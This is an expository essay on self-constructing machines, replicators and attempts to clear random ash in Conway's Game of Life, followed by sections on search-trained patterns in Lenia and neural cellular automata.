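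In a slow salvo all the gliders travel in the same direction, and each collision settles down before the next glider arrives. The first glider might turn a block into some other still life, the second might turn that into a pair of objects, and so on until the target has become the object the builder wants. Since nothing happens between collisions, the builder can make the gaps as long as necessary. The only things to get right are the lanes and the order. (If an intermediate object is a blinker, the delay also has to be an even number of generations.)

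Some objects can't be made this way directly, because their recipes require gliders from several sides at once. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, an account by a member of the Life community, explains how a slow salvo can first build a "seed", a group of still lifes. One more glider then turns the seed into the gliders of the original recipe, travelling in the right directions at the right times. A slow salvo can therefore build anything that colliding gliders can build. This includes all the parts a computer needs, but not every pattern, since a Garden of Eden has no predecessor.

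A machine also has to send gliders along many different lanes from a fixed position. It does this with a construction arm, whose parts are not physically connected. The shoulder stays fixed and fires gliders at the elbow, a block some distance away. Certain groups of gliders push the elbow further out, others pull it back, and others make it emit a glider at a right angle. The emitted gliders hit the hand, which is the object under construction.

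The 15-glider project provides an elbow with simple numbers. Adam Goucher searched through strings of 0s and 1s and found one operation that pulls the elbow in by three diagonal cells, one that pushes it out by four, and one that emits a glider without destroying the elbow. Suppose a recipe needs gliders in lanes 0, 5 and 3, counted in diagonal cells from the elbow's starting point, and that firing doesn't move the elbow:

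| Operations | Elbow's position afterwards | Result at the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | Glider in lane 0 |
| Push, push, pull | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 | – |
| Fire | 5 | Glider in lane 5 |
| Push, pull, pull | 5 + 4 − 3 − 3 = 3 | – |
| Fire | 3 | Glider in lane 3 |

Three gliders take nine operations. A push followed by a pull moves the elbow by one, so it can reach any whole-number position. It reaches only half the lanes a glider could use, just as a bishop reaches only half the squares of a chessboard. However, *New Wrinkles* reports a proof by construction that half the lanes are enough.

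Simon Ekström simplified the arm further in December 2015 by showing that a single lane of gliders, at least 90 generations apart, can operate an elbow that builds anything a slow salvo can. The spacing of the gliders then encodes the whole recipe. Any circuit that can send out gliders at this rate becomes a construction arm if there is a block in the lane.

### The machines that people have built

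Paul Chapman and Dave Greene announced the first programmable constructor with an elbow and a hand on 24 May 2004, in *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*. The machine measures 4,235 by 2,765 cells. Its program is a row of boats and blocks, which stand for 1s and 0s. The machine reads one bit every 850 generations, and a decoder converts the bits into five commands. Four work the arm and one shuts the machine down. The example program turned a block into an eater in 122,221 generations.

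Chapman claimed universality only "tentatively", because nobody had yet found recipes for placing eaters close together. The machine also destroyed its program while reading it. To reproduce, it would have needed to read the bits without destroying them and copy them for its offspring, which is the job of von Neumann's B. According to *New Wrinkles*, nobody ever wrote a different recipe for the prototype in its original form, apparently because it was too hard to program.

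Andrew Wade's Gemini, published in May 2010, was the first spaceship in Life that moves by constructing itself. It is based on the prototype, but has two arms that fire slow salvos at right angles to each other, so each glider meets a partner from the other salvo. Twelve channels of gliders carry the instructions. According to *Building the Waterbear spaceship*, every earlier spaceship had travelled along the rows, along the columns or diagonally. Gemini moves five cells along one axis for every cell along the other, which is possible because the position of the next copy can be chosen.

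Gemini erases its old body, so there is only ever one Gemini. In November 2013, Greene built the first replicator in Life, which uses a single arm to make copies along a line. In November 2017, Oscar Cunningham completed Hydra, a pattern that builds more and more branches as it grows.

Goucher's 0E0P metacell of 2018 can spread in two dimensions. Like the OTCA metapixel, it simulates one cell of an automaton. The metapixel uses a full-sized machine even for an off cell, but Goucher's design leaves the space empty, so when a cell has to turn on, the neighbouring metacells must build a complete new one there, including its instructions. *New Wrinkles* calls the metacell one of the largest structures ever assembled in Life, and reports that Golly could not run it through a full cycle in a reasonable time. The metacell comes closest to von Neumann's replicator with a passenger, because each copy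 also simulates a cell. A glider made of these metacells would cross the real grid by building new metacells at its front and removing old ones at its back. A computer made of them could do anything the simulated rule allowed.

### Fifteen gliders and one row of cells

The machines described so far store their recipes in long rows of objects or streams of gliders. The 15-glider project stores a recipe of any length in a single distance. One part of the machine approaches another, moving one cell diagonally every 12 generations. Suppose they start D cells apart and a glider flies out to meet the approaching part. They meet after 3D generations, and the returning signal takes another 3D. By then the approaching part has covered D/2, so the distance has halved. On each round trip the machine registers whether the halved distance had to be rounded down, which gives it one bit. A long enough starting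 distance can supply all the bits of a recipe.

On 9 November 2022, Pavel Grankovskiy shared a demonstration in which 16 gliders built a decimal counter and removed all their own debris. A later improvement reduced the number of gliders to 15. Together they have only 75 on cells, but they start around 2^1,200,000 cells apart, because the machine uses about 1.2 million bits just to build a better construction arm and each bit doubles the distance.

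Nobody can simulate that, so in the demonstration the machine read only 28 bits from an actual distance, and extra spaceships supplied the other million or more. The builders spaced everything so that the construction would proceed as if the machine had read all the bits itself. This is good evidence that the design works, though nobody has run it from beginning to end. The design would be of little use in Flint's grid, because a distance of up to 10^30 cells can encode only about 100 bits, and the corner's width of 10^20 cells can encode only 66.

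On 1 December 2025, a builder who goes by Hippo.69 completed a spaceship that starts as a single row of cells, about 3.7 billion cells long. Several contributors had worked on the project over nine years. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* describes how it works. A reaction burns along a row of blinkers, and the gaps between the blinkers determine which spaceships come out. Those ships use slow salvos to build a tape reader, which works through a much longer row of blinkers and builds a universal constructor. The constructor then rebuilds the original row somewhere else. Five weeks later Hippo.69 had a version less than a quarter of the size. Both spaceships start with no machinery and build all of it from their own row.

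### Why large machines move by rebuilding

A machine in Life can't be pushed the way a table can, because nothing holds its parts together. If a glider shifts one eater by a cell, the eater next to it stays where it is, and the circuit no longer works. Most collisions would turn the eater into something else rather than shift it. It is usually easier to construct another machine in the new place and destroy the original.

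Some large spaceships crawl instead. The one completed on 28 December 2014 uses an active pattern that climbs 23 cells and shifts sideways by five every 79 generations, as long as it has a suitable trail. The rest of the ship lays more trail. Such ships also do a lot of building, and a fixed reaction at their centre sets their speed and direction. A computer with stationary eaters and reflectors could travel this way only if every part were redesigned.

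The Demonoid, a relative of Gemini that moves diagonally, needs few parts to rebuild itself. In a version from June 2017, each construction arm has only 19 still lifes. The arm first builds a temporary reflector in its own lane, which lets it reach round a second corner and build the next copy. It then removes the reflector and fires spaceships backwards to destroy the old copy. The gliders that carry the recipe survive because they are already in flight between the two ends of the ship.

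An agent could keep its memory in such a stream too. If a lane carries one bit every 90 generations, the minimum spacing in Ekström's recipes, a memory of 10^20 bits in a single lane would take 9 × 10^21 generations to pass any point. The hypothetical machine with 10^20 gates could make 225 decisions in that time. The stream would also be about 2 × 10^21 cells long, while Flint's corner is only 10^20 cells wide. Spread over 1,000 lanes, the memory would pass in 9 × 10^18 generations, less than the time for one decision.

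The agent may want to change its memory while it is being copied. It could stop learning until the move is over, or it could keep a list of changes and send that list at the end. It also shouldn't erase the old body until the new one has passed a test. None of the self-building spaceships needs such a test, because nothing interferes with them. If the old body keeps thinking after the new one has started, there are two agents with different memories.

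The sensors are harder to move than the memory. A machine that relies on echoes has receivers in particular lanes, and its warning posts and beacons are in fixed positions. An echo already in transit when the machine moves will arrive where the receiver used to be. The old sensors therefore have to keep working and sending signals to the new body until the new ones are ready. Nobody appears to have built a spaceship that does this.

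Flint's machine might avoid most of these problems by never moving. It has to influence an area far larger than itself, and it could do this by building new parts at its edges or sending out copies. The original would keep its memory and sensors, and each copy would need only the part of that memory its job requires.

### Building in empty space

All these machines rely on the cells they build in being empty, apart from any target they put there themselves. Codd's arm extends into an empty area. A Langton loop stops reproducing when another loop is in its way. It withdraws its arm, and its instructions disappear one by one. A colony ends up as a growing ring of live loops around dead ones. The constructors in Life lack even this reaction. They follow their recipes in order without checking the results, so if an unexpected blinker changes the outcome of one collision, every later glider hits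 the wrong target.

In von Neumann's kinematic model, which he described before he adopted cells, a machine floats on a lake among loose girders, switches and muscles. It waits for parts to bump into it, tests each one to identify it, and keeps the ones it needs, so its construction depends on sensing. Burks found the movement of parts too remote from both physics and logic to be worth the complications. In a cellular automaton, a blank cell can become any part on command, so a machine doesn't have to look for parts or identify them. This made it much easier to prove that a machine could reproduce itself, but it also removed the step in which the machine had to deal with things it hadn't made.

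A contributor to the thread *Life inside the game of life* argued that replicators that reproduce in an empty or uniform environment are very unlike living things, which exploit structure in their non-living surroundings. The contributor applied the same objection to proposed replicators that would first clear away random debris, because these would still reproduce in the empty space they had made.

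The objection holds for every machine described here. But it doesn't show that a replicator in Life has to exploit its surroundings, because a constructor needs only an empty area and a recipe. Structure in ash might still save the constructor some work. *New Wrinkles* notes that a slow salvo can start from almost any small, common piece of ash. In the 1990s Nick Gotts found a recipe of 53 gliders that builds a switch engine, a moving pattern that leaves a trail of blocks and grows without limit.

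Gotts followed up work by Rich Schroeppel on a universe where each cell has only a tiny chance of being on at the start. Nearly all the objects in such a universe are blocks and blinkers, far apart. When a rare glider hits one, it can start a chain reaction that releases more gliders. Schroeppel showed that such chains would eventually produce salvos of any length, and conjectured that one of them would be a replicator aimed at a distant block. The replicator would use this block, which it didn't have to build, as its hand. Schroeppel could rely on an infinite universe to contain a salvo aimed correctly by chance, but a machine in ash has to find a suitable block, learn its exact position and keep the surrounding debris out of the reaction.

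## Clearing a random surrounding: the experiments so far

Every constructor built in Life so far needs empty cells to build in, but the cells outside the corner of Flint's grid start in random states. These settle into ash, so the control question in Life becomes whether a machine can clear ash. In a comment on Flint's post, Oscar Cunningham summarized the view among Life enthusiasts that nobody knows how to do this or has shown that it is impossible.

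The machine might not have to clear everything. Only about 3 percent of the cells in ash are on, so if the smiley face has a background of off cells, the ash already matches about 97 percent of it. But the machine would still have to clear the places where it draws and the routes to them. If the lines of the face cover a tenth of the grid, that leaves 10^59 cells to clear instead of 10^60.

Shintyakov (2008), in *Ash*, asked a newsgroup what was known about ash and how it reacts with gliders. Dave Greene replied in January 2009 that destroying an object is easy when you know what it is and exactly where it is. A machine in ash has neither piece of information, and its probes change whatever they hit. Most experimenters have therefore fired gliders into the ash blindly, without trying to identify anything, hoping that the collisions remove more debris than they leave.

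### What stops a stream of gliders

An eater in the right position absorbs every glider that comes down its lane. Some other still lifes can do this too, by absorbing gliders in pairs. One glider leaves a boat attached to the object, and the next removes the boat. itaibn, who started the thread *Life inside the game of life*, used a census of ash to estimate that a lane would extend 2.6 million cells before it met an eater. Later trials showed that the estimate was far too optimistic. It left out the pair-absorbing objects and the eaters that gliders create, since one of the possible two-glider collisions produces an eater. The most frequent obstacle was the beacon, a small oscillator that can absorb any stream with a constant interval between gliders. itaibn thought that an irregular stream should be able to destroy it.

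Crystals are a different problem because they grow. When a glider hits a block in a certain way, the remains can catch the next glider and become slightly longer, and this can repeat until the crystal reaches the gun. Callahan (1994), in *Louis Howell's question of block clearing in life (simple solution)*, described one that forms when the gliders are more than about 60 generations apart and leaves a trail of pairs of beehives. In itaibn's trials, crystals often formed and then broke up. They were wider than the lane, so they eventually ran into debris beside it. itaibn wondered whether a crystal could widen a lane, if there were a reliable way to destroy it afterwards.

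Ash may also contain guns. Cunningham expected most guns that form by chance to be destroyed by the chaos they cause, and the rest to end up firing into an eater. Such a gun is harmless until a machine clears away the eater, and then its gliders stream straight at the machine. Such guns must be rare, but a machine that has to clear most of 10^60 cells is likely to meet some.

### Cutting a lane

In the earliest trials, Callahan changed a Life simulator to place a new glider at a fixed point at regular intervals, because a real gun would have been too fragile. With 30 generations between gliders, the debris always backed up to the source. An interval of 24 seemed better, since it avoided the larger explosions that blocks can cause, but he had not tested this carefully. He described how a stream advances for a while through small, contained reactions, then sets off an explosion. New gliders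 keep feeding the explosion, which destroys most of the lane. He suggested firing in pulses, with pauses to let any explosion settle.

About twenty years later, itaibn tested longer intervals with a script. It filled overlapping 400-by-400-cell squares along a diagonal about 10,000 cells long, switching on half the cells at random, and let the strip settle into ash. It then placed gliders at one end, one at a time, always in the same lane.

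| Generations between gliders | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 | No lasting lane |
| 100 | No lasting lane |
| 200 | A lane, at a cost of about 20 gliders per cell |
| 1,000 | A lane |
| Odd intervals | Sometimes a few thousand cells of progress, then retreat |

In some runs the lane reached 10,000 cells. At an interval of 200 and 20 gliders per cell, that takes about 200,000 gliders and 40 million generations. Long intervals worked better, which fits Callahan's diagnosis, because they give most explosions time to die down. The failure of odd intervals was more surprising, because another contributor had recommended them on the grounds that a common crystal forms only at even ones. itaibn suspected that the crystals somehow helped, but was not sure of the result. All the tests were informal, without statistics, and a lane could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance.

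The script also made the task easier in two ways. It erased a small box around the launch point before placing each glider, so debris could never disable the source, whereas it could disable a real gun. The strip also had empty space on both sides, so stray gliders could escape.

Twenty gliders per cell is a lot. By the estimate used earlier for pinging, a glider gets about 13 cells into ash before it hits something, so there is roughly one object in the way for every 13 cells. Clearing those 13 cells took about 260 gliders. Nearly all of them must have hit something, because a glider that hits nothing flies out of the far end. One collision hit the original object, and the rest hit debris from earlier collisions. If each collision removes one object from the lane and leaves m new ones on average, the total number of collisions per original object is 1/(1 − m), so 260 collisions imply that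 m is about 0.996. The gliders were making almost as much debris as they removed, so it is not surprising that a change of interval could turn progress into retreat.

A machine needs more than one lane to build anything. itaibn tried to widen the lane by firing 1,000 gliders, then 1,000 more one cell over, and so on. This seemed to work at first, but in January 2015 itaibn added a note that it had failed in further trials. Lightweight spaceships did not seem able to cut even a narrow path.

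Cunningham later fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path 20 cells wide, but it didn't work. The commenter JenniferRM, who had run a similar experiment with glider guns, recognised the result as the same "stalagmite of ash" her guns had produced. She suggested trying ever larger sets of guns with different spacings and timings, but expected that no general "cleaning ray" exists.

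Callahan and itaibn each suggested a way to make do with narrow lanes. A replicator could occupy a network of tunnels and leave the ash between them alone, which is safe as long as nothing touches it. itaibn imagined placing single logic gates where the tunnels cross, so that no cleared area would have to be larger than one gate. But a gate is much wider than a lane, so the machine would still need a way to clear a small area.

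### Clearing an area

Callahan found a method that clears blocks, provided they are the only debris and are far enough apart. It uses three gliders in a row, flying along the edge of the area. They destroy the first block that touches the outermost diagonal line of cells, without affecting any block further in. If at most k blocks touch each line, k of these triplets are certain to clear the outermost line. The machine then aims one line further in and repeats the procedure. Clearing an area w lines wide takes 3kw gliders, and the method works without detecting where the blocks are.

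Real ash contains other objects, packed closely enough for one reaction to run into the next, so Callahan also looked for a stream that could deal with many possible objects. In a deterministic world, each situation has only one outcome, though different situations can have the same one. So if the machine sends the same gliders whatever is there, the number of possibilities can't grow, and it might eventually fall until only empty space remains. He proposed a computer search over the gaps between gliders, from 14 to 40 generations, for a stream that keeps its explosions as small as possible. However, an object may use up only the first few gliders, and the rest then fly on as a different stream, which may cause a large explosion at the next object. Callahan doubted that the method could handle every possibility in dense ash.

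Gurkenglas proposed stirring the whole grid instead. The machine would shelter behind its wall, wait 10^40 generations for the surroundings to settle, cover them with gliders, and repeat this 10^10 times. Gurkenglas expected each round to leave simpler debris, which the machine could then take apart piece by piece. All the rounds would take 10^50 generations in total, well within the limit. However, the settling time on a grid this size could be about 10^50 generations if Cornu and Hilhorst's power law extends that far. There is also little reason to expect stirring to leave the grid cleaner, because random regions settle to nearly the same density from a wide range of starting densities.

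The most detailed proposal tests an area one cell at a time. A contributor to *Life inside the game of life* described it as a loop:

1. The machine clears a lane to the site and pushes a block out along it, to serve as the elbow of a construction arm.
2. At the cell to be tested, it builds a reaction that produces a spark, a few cells that vanish almost at once. In empty space the reaction also sends back a glider, which a small object near the elbow turns towards the machine.
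3. If the glider arrives on time, the machine counts the cell as clear and tests the next one.
4. If no glider arrives, the machine clears the lane again, puts out a new elbow and starts again from the first cell.

The machine has to go back to the first cell because the failed test may have scattered debris over cells that had already passed. Ideally, the spark would both detect and destroy common objects, including blocks, blinkers, beehives and ships (six-cell still lifes). If it hit something rarer and caused an explosion, the explosion would at least turn the rare object into ordinary ash, which the next attempt might be able to handle.

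Nobody had found such a spark, which would have to work on every common object in every orientation, and on a blinker in either phase. In Shintyakov's thread, Greene had described much the same loop, with the machine behind a screen of blocks that it might have to repair after each accident. He expected the machine to get stuck quickly on "cleaner-proof" ash, such as an eater that absorbs the test reaction and survives. It would then start over forever unless it detected the repeated failure and switched to a different test. The forum contributor thought that even in ordinary ash, repeated explosions might undo all the machine's progress.

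### Work since 2021

In 2009 Greene thought a reliable ash cleaner was very unlikely to exist, but he had become more optimistic by the time he commented on Flint's post. He wrote that there had been "a really significant amount of progress" since Flint published the question, and pointed to experiments from October 2021. He said a workable method was not yet proven but was "looking a lot more likely" than a year earlier. It would not be foolproof, but he thought it might be reliable enough for a very slow smiley-face builder to succeed in more than 99 percent of surroundings. His comment includes no measurements, so this is an expert's judgement of work in progress.

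The search was still going on in the summer of 2026. According to a post in the forum thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, an enthusiast called PK22 was looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash, and found instead that a block can absorb a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship arriving together. Other members treated this as a puzzle and built oscillators based on it, the smallest measuring 77 by 58 cells. The finding matters for clearing ash because blocks are among the most common objects in it, and one in the wrong place could stop a whole stream of these pairs.

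### How often a replicator can afford to fail

A cleaner doesn't have to be perfect if it can replace its losses. The forum contributor who described the spark test wrote that a replicator "just has to fail less than one time in two". Suppose each replicator tries to clear a plot and build a copy there. With probability p the attempt fails and destroys the replicator. If it succeeds, there are two replicators. The expected number after one attempt is 2(1 − p), which is more than one exactly when p is less than one half.

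Even then, bad luck could wipe out a small population. Let q be the chance that all the descendants of a single replicator eventually die out. Either the replicator fails at once, or it becomes two and both lines die out:

q = p + (1 − p)q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = p/(1 − p), and the smaller one is the probability that a single line dies out. If p is 0.4, that probability is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. With twelve independent starters, the chance that every line dies out is (2/3)^12, or 0.8 percent, so the population has a more than 99 percent chance of surviving.

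Flint's corner has room for far more than twelve machines. If each were 100,000 cells wide, slightly wider than Goucher's universal constructor, about 2 × 10^15 would fit along the corner's two inner edges. If their fates were independent, the population would almost certainly survive with p even slightly below one half, but would be certain to die out eventually with p at one half or above. The chance of success would therefore jump from nearly zero to nearly one as improvements to the design brought p below one half.

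The condition is less strict if many failures are harmless. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s, destroys the machine with probability d, and otherwise leaves it able to try again. The line then dies out with probability d/s, provided s is larger than d. A machine that succeeds in 3 percent of attempts and dies in 2 percent therefore has a line as likely to die out as one that succeeds in 60 percent and dies in 40. The restart in the spark test is valuable because it lets the machine fail to clear ash most of the time, as long as few of those failures destroy it.

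But the condition is stricter if failures spread. A wrecked machine becomes debris and may destroy its neighbours. If each failure destroys w machines, the population grows only when 1 − p is greater than pw, so p must be less than 1/(1 + w). If a failure destroys only the machine itself, w is 1 and the limit is still 50 percent. If it also destroys all eight neighbours, w is 9 and the limit falls to 10 percent.

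A growing colony also runs out of room in the middle, so only the machines at its edge can keep making copies. For the picture, the colony has to advance across the whole grid, clear up its own wrecks and deal with any place where an earlier attempt failed. It isn't enough for some machines to survive somewhere. Greene stated part of this requirement in 2009, that the replicator has to clear more than one replicator's worth of space, on average, before it blows up.

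### Is there enough time?

At 20 gliders per cell and 200 generations per glider, itaibn's lanes advanced one cell every 4,000 generations. A single machine clearing the grid at that rate would need 4 × 10^63 generations for 10^60 cells, but Flint allows 10^60. It would finish one part in 4,000. (Each step of a lane clears a strip a few cells across, which might reduce the total by a factor of ten or so, but not by 4,000.)

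A few thousand machines would provide enough labour, and the corner has room for 10^30 machines of 100,000 by 100,000 cells. One obstacle to doing without replication is that machines in the corner can't reach most of the grid. Gliders from the corner fly diagonally and the usual spaceships fly along the rows and columns, and together these routes cover less than a billionth of the grid. To clear the rest, machines would have to leave the corner. A large machine in Life moves by building itself again in a new place, so it would need the same ability to clear a plot and build there as a replicator does.

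The other obstacle is that nothing would replace lost machines. If each move fails with probability 0.4, all 10^30 machines will probably be gone after about 135 moves, but crossing the grid takes 10^25 moves of 100,000 cells each. For even one machine to have a good chance of getting across, the risk of failure per move would have to be below about 10^−23, whereas replicators can tolerate a risk of nearly one half. A designer who wants to avoid replication would need machines that almost never fail, or that repair each other so well that almost none are lost.

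With replication, there is enough time that a shortage of it is not what makes the problem hard. If each cell gets a million generations instead of 4,000, that is enough for a spark test with a return trip across a plot 100,000 cells wide. Clearing one plot of 10^10 cells then takes 10^16 generations. A colony that advances one plot at a time crosses the grid in about 10^41 generations, plus the time for building. It could restart each plot 10^19 times on average and still finish. The restarts help only if the ash gets cleaner in the long run, and no amount of time will get a machine past an eater that defeats every test it has.

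### Sparse surroundings

Much of the difficulty disappears if the surroundings start out nearly empty. Suppose each cell is on with probability ε instead of one half. One or two on cells with no others nearby die at once. Three leave something behind only if they form a straight row, which is a blinker, or an L, which becomes a block. The row has two possible orientations and the L has four, so for small ε there are about 6ε³ objects per cell.

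If ε is one in a thousand, that is one object for every 170 million cells. A plot the size of Chapman and Greene's prototype constructor, 4,235 by 2,765 cells, would be empty 93 percent of the time, whereas in ordinary ash it would contain about 76,000 objects. A replicator that chose plots at random without clearing them would be well below the break-even limit, if debris in the plot were its only danger and a failure destroyed nothing else. Goucher's much larger constructor would still have about 37 objects in its way, but nearly all of them would be single blocks and blinkers, thousands of cells apart. Callahan's triplets would clear the blocks, but Louis Howell, whose question had prompted them, noted that a machine would also need a method for blinkers.

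Callahan himself thought sparse fields were an unrealistic model, because even a small starting pattern can produce a large patch of debris at the usual density. The R-pentomino has only five cells and eight orientations, so if ε were one in a thousand, there would be one R-pentomino for about every 750,000 blocks and blinkers, or nearly 10^46 on Flint's grid. But a colony of replicators could build around such patches, or lose a few members to them. Greene referred Shintyakov to Nick Gotts's work on sparse grids, where chain reactions between distant objects may eventually assemble a replicator without a designer. Conway's prediction that self-reproducing animals would emerge in a large random Life space is easier to believe for a sparse grid, because the first replicator would have room to spread.

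A sparse grid makes the control question easier, though, just as a better-behaved rule does. Flint's coin flips leave no large empty areas for a colony to start from.

### Feasible or insoluble?

Opinions about the original question differ widely. JBlack, who commented on Flint's post, strongly expected that no pattern in the corner could withstand random surroundings in Life, and thought other automata were more promising. The case for calling the problem insoluble is that a machine must identify an unfamiliar object before it can take it apart, but the probes that might identify the object also change it and can spread the debris.

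Another commenter thought the task was possible and didn't require AI. On the tape of a Turing machine, a program could draw a face over any random symbols, because the head can overwrite whatever it finds. The commenter wanted an "infectious Turing machine" that would do the same in Life. But Life has no overwrite operation. Whether a glider turns a cell off depends on the cells around it, so a clearing method would have to supply that operation.

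A cleaner may not need to identify what it clears, which weakens the argument from sensing. itaibn's gliders cut lanes through ash blindly, and Callahan's triplets clear blocks without locating them. Different states in Life can also evolve into the same state, so no general law forbids a blind method that works on everything common. But the successful lanes were only one glider wide and had a source that nothing could damage, and both attempts at a wider path failed. Greene, who has followed the problem for longer than most, bases his optimism on later experiments. Settling the question would require knowing the chance that a real constructor, surrounded by real ash, clears a plot and builds a working copy before it destroys itself.

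## Patterns and rules found by training or search

People built the Life machines described so far by assembling known parts under a fixed rule. A computer can instead try many thousands of rules and patterns together and keep those that behave well. This method has produced moving patterns far more robust than a glider. But it is harder to tell how much such a pattern achieves by itself, because a rule adjusted for the purpose may account for most of its behavior.

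To test whether a competence lies in the pattern or the rule, we can change the pattern and keep the rule. If we replace Rendell's Turing machine with a random grid, Life will not double a row of 1s, so that competence lies in the pattern. Under the rule that copies every pattern, copying happens whatever pattern we start with, so it lies in the rule. The competence can also belong to an optimiser outside the grid. Anyone who designs a Life pattern is an outside optimiser too, so the important distinction is whether the optimiser stops before the run begins or keeps intervening.

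### Lenia

Lenia is a continuous relative of Life that Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) used it to test an automated search for varied patterns. A Lenia cell can have any value from 0 to 1, and it responds to a surrounding disc of cells whose radius can reach 40 cells. The kernel, a set of weights for each distance from the cell, turns the values in the disc into a weighted average. A growth function converts this average into a rise or fall in the cell's value.

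Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, used ten pairs of kernels and growth functions at once. Their update can be written as

A_(t+1)(x) = clip( A_t(x) + (1/T) Σ_k h_k G_k(u_k(x)) )

G_k(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ_k)² / 2σ_k²) − 1

Here A_t(x) is the value of cell x in generation t, u_k(x) is the average that kernel k gives around x, and h_k is the weight given to kernel k and its growth function G_k. T sets the step size, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. G_k is 1 when the average equals μ_k and falls towards −1 on both sides. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, for example, a cell's value rises if the average is between about 0.18 and 0.42 and falls otherwise, much as a cell in Life dies if it has too few or too many live neighbours.

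Lenia can probably run any program, but *A Path to Universal Neural Cellular Automata* (Béna, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is hard to prove because small disturbances can grow over time and smooth, blurry patterns make poor wires and gates.

### A search with obstacles

Hamon and colleagues wanted a compact body that moves and survives collisions. They put obstacles on a second layer of the grid and wrote a rule by hand that sharply lowers cell values wherever there is an obstacle. A pattern cannot move, damage or otherwise affect an obstacle. It also cannot detect one from a distance, only through the dent the obstacle makes in it.

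The search adjusts 130 numbers in the rule and the 1,600 cell values of a 40-by-40 starting square:

1. It tries 40 random settings and records where each pattern's centre of mass is after 50 generations.
2. It picks a target position, often slightly beyond those that earlier patterns reached.
3. It takes the recorded settings that came closest to the target. In four rounds out of five, it also mutates them at random.
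4. It runs the pattern for 50 generations among eight randomly placed discs and compares the result with a blob at the target. It then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the difference, and changes them all to reduce it. This is gradient descent. The search takes 15 such steps after a mutation and 125 otherwise.
5. It tests the new settings on 20 obstacle layouts, records the average position reached, and returns to step 2, for 120 rounds in all.

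During the search, only the right half of the 256-by-256 grid contains disc-shaped obstacles. Early targets lie in open space, and later ones force the pattern to go through the obstacles. When Hamon and colleagues left out the obstacles, they got faster patterns that were much easier to destroy. When they replaced gradient descent with random mutation, most patterns died out or spread without limit.

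Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave moving patterns. Of these, 261 survived more than 95 percent of their obstacle tests. Random sampling with the same number of simulations, 117,000, found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which also passed the 95 percent mark. However, two of the search runs produced 183 of the 261 robust patterns, and one produced none.

### How well the patterns survive

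Each obstacle test lasted 2,000 generations, 40 times as long as a training run. The grid contained 24 discs with a radius of ten cells, including one placed in the pattern's path. To pass, the pattern had to end as a single clump without having grown or shrunk too much. It did not have to reach any particular place.

Hamon and colleagues then tried conditions that the search had never included, using the ten fastest robust patterns from each of three sources: their own search, random sampling, and Chan's earlier collection, which people had found partly by hand. Doubling the number of stationary discs made almost no difference to any group. Moving discs separated them clearly:

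| Speed of discs, cells per generation | Directed search | Random sampling | Earlier collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | 77% | 74% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| 1 | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| 2 | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 32% | 7% | 0% |

The patterns from the directed search also survived every trial in which only a random fifth of the cells updated in each generation. When scaled to between 0.65 and 2.15 times their original size, they survived every trial, and at 0.15 times they survived 90 percent of trials. Strong enough noise destroyed them. In less formal trials, they moved past walls and out of dead ends.

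These ten patterns may be closely related. They averaged 1.94 cells per generation among obstacles, and only one run of the search produced anything faster than 1.8, so several of them must have come from that run. The figures show how robust the best patterns can be, not what a typical run will find.

### Where the body plan is stored

When Hamon and colleagues erased part of a pattern, it changed direction and grew the missing part back, though no group of cells acts as a brain. The pattern moves by growing at the front and dying at the back. Erasing part of it changes the averages around the gap, which changes where the pattern grows next and therefore which way it moves.

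A plain disc the same size as the trained starting square, but brighter on one side, grew into the same body. A much larger disc split into several bodies, while smaller or perfectly symmetrical discs often died. The starting pattern therefore has to supply little more than a suitable amount of material and a direction. The rule contains the body plan, and an outside optimiser put it there. The target positions were part of the search program, and the finished pattern has no target of its own.

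Under some rules, Hamon and colleagues saw births in which a collision between two bodies left extra material that grew into a third. Unlike von Neumann's machine, the parents did not copy a description of themselves. The rule turns any suitable blob into the same body, so a parent has no traits of its own to pass on.

Patterns that need different parameter settings can't run on the same grid, because each needs its own rule. Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025) developed *Flow-Lenia*, a version of Lenia that conserves the total amount of material and lets the rule's parameters vary from place to place, so several species can share a grid and compete for material. Part of the rule therefore becomes part of the pattern and can differ between individuals.

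### A neural network as the rule

In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network, the same one for every cell. Each cell holds several numbers. In every generation, the network takes in the numbers of a cell and its neighbours and calculates how much to add to each of that cell's numbers. To train the network, a computer runs the grid for a few dozen generations, compares the result with the desired one, and works backwards through those generations to calculate how to adjust the network. Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with rules that grow a chosen picture from a single cell and repair it after damage.

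Training a growing neural automaton can produce a rule that grows a smiley face from one cell, but this does not answer the control question. Flint replied that this training optimises the rule, not a construction within it. Whoever trains the rule influences every cell in every generation, including the cells that Flint's designer is not allowed to touch.

### Balancing a pole

In *Towards self-organized control*, Variengien, Pontes-Filho and colleagues (2021) trained a neural automaton on a standard control problem, keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The grid has 32 by 32 cells, and the rule has 1,854 trainable numbers. Eight input cells, two for each reading, receive the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. After 50 to 60 generations, whichever of two output cells has the larger value determines the direction of the push.

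Variengien and colleagues trained the automaton with deep Q-learning, in which each output estimates the total future reward for one of the two pushes. At first the outputs settled on constant values whatever the inputs were. They avoided this by first training the automaton to average its inputs, which taught it to carry signals across the grid. During training, they also damaged half of the grids by filling a circle with random values.

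The trained automaton kept the pole up for an average of 13,273 pushes, about 700,000 generations, although runs varied widely. The average fell to 2,598 pushes when damage came just after new readings, as in training, and to 392 when damage could come at any time. The backup inputs gave uneven protection. In a test that also included damage and noise, the pole stayed up for 925 pushes without one of the two angle cells, but only 54 without the other.

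Every run starts from a grid of random values, which organises itself within about 50 generations, so the skill comes from the rule rather than from a particular starting pattern. Variengien and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot adapt to a new environment once training ends. Like a chess program, it also has protected channels, because the cart is outside the grid and the damage never touches the input cells.

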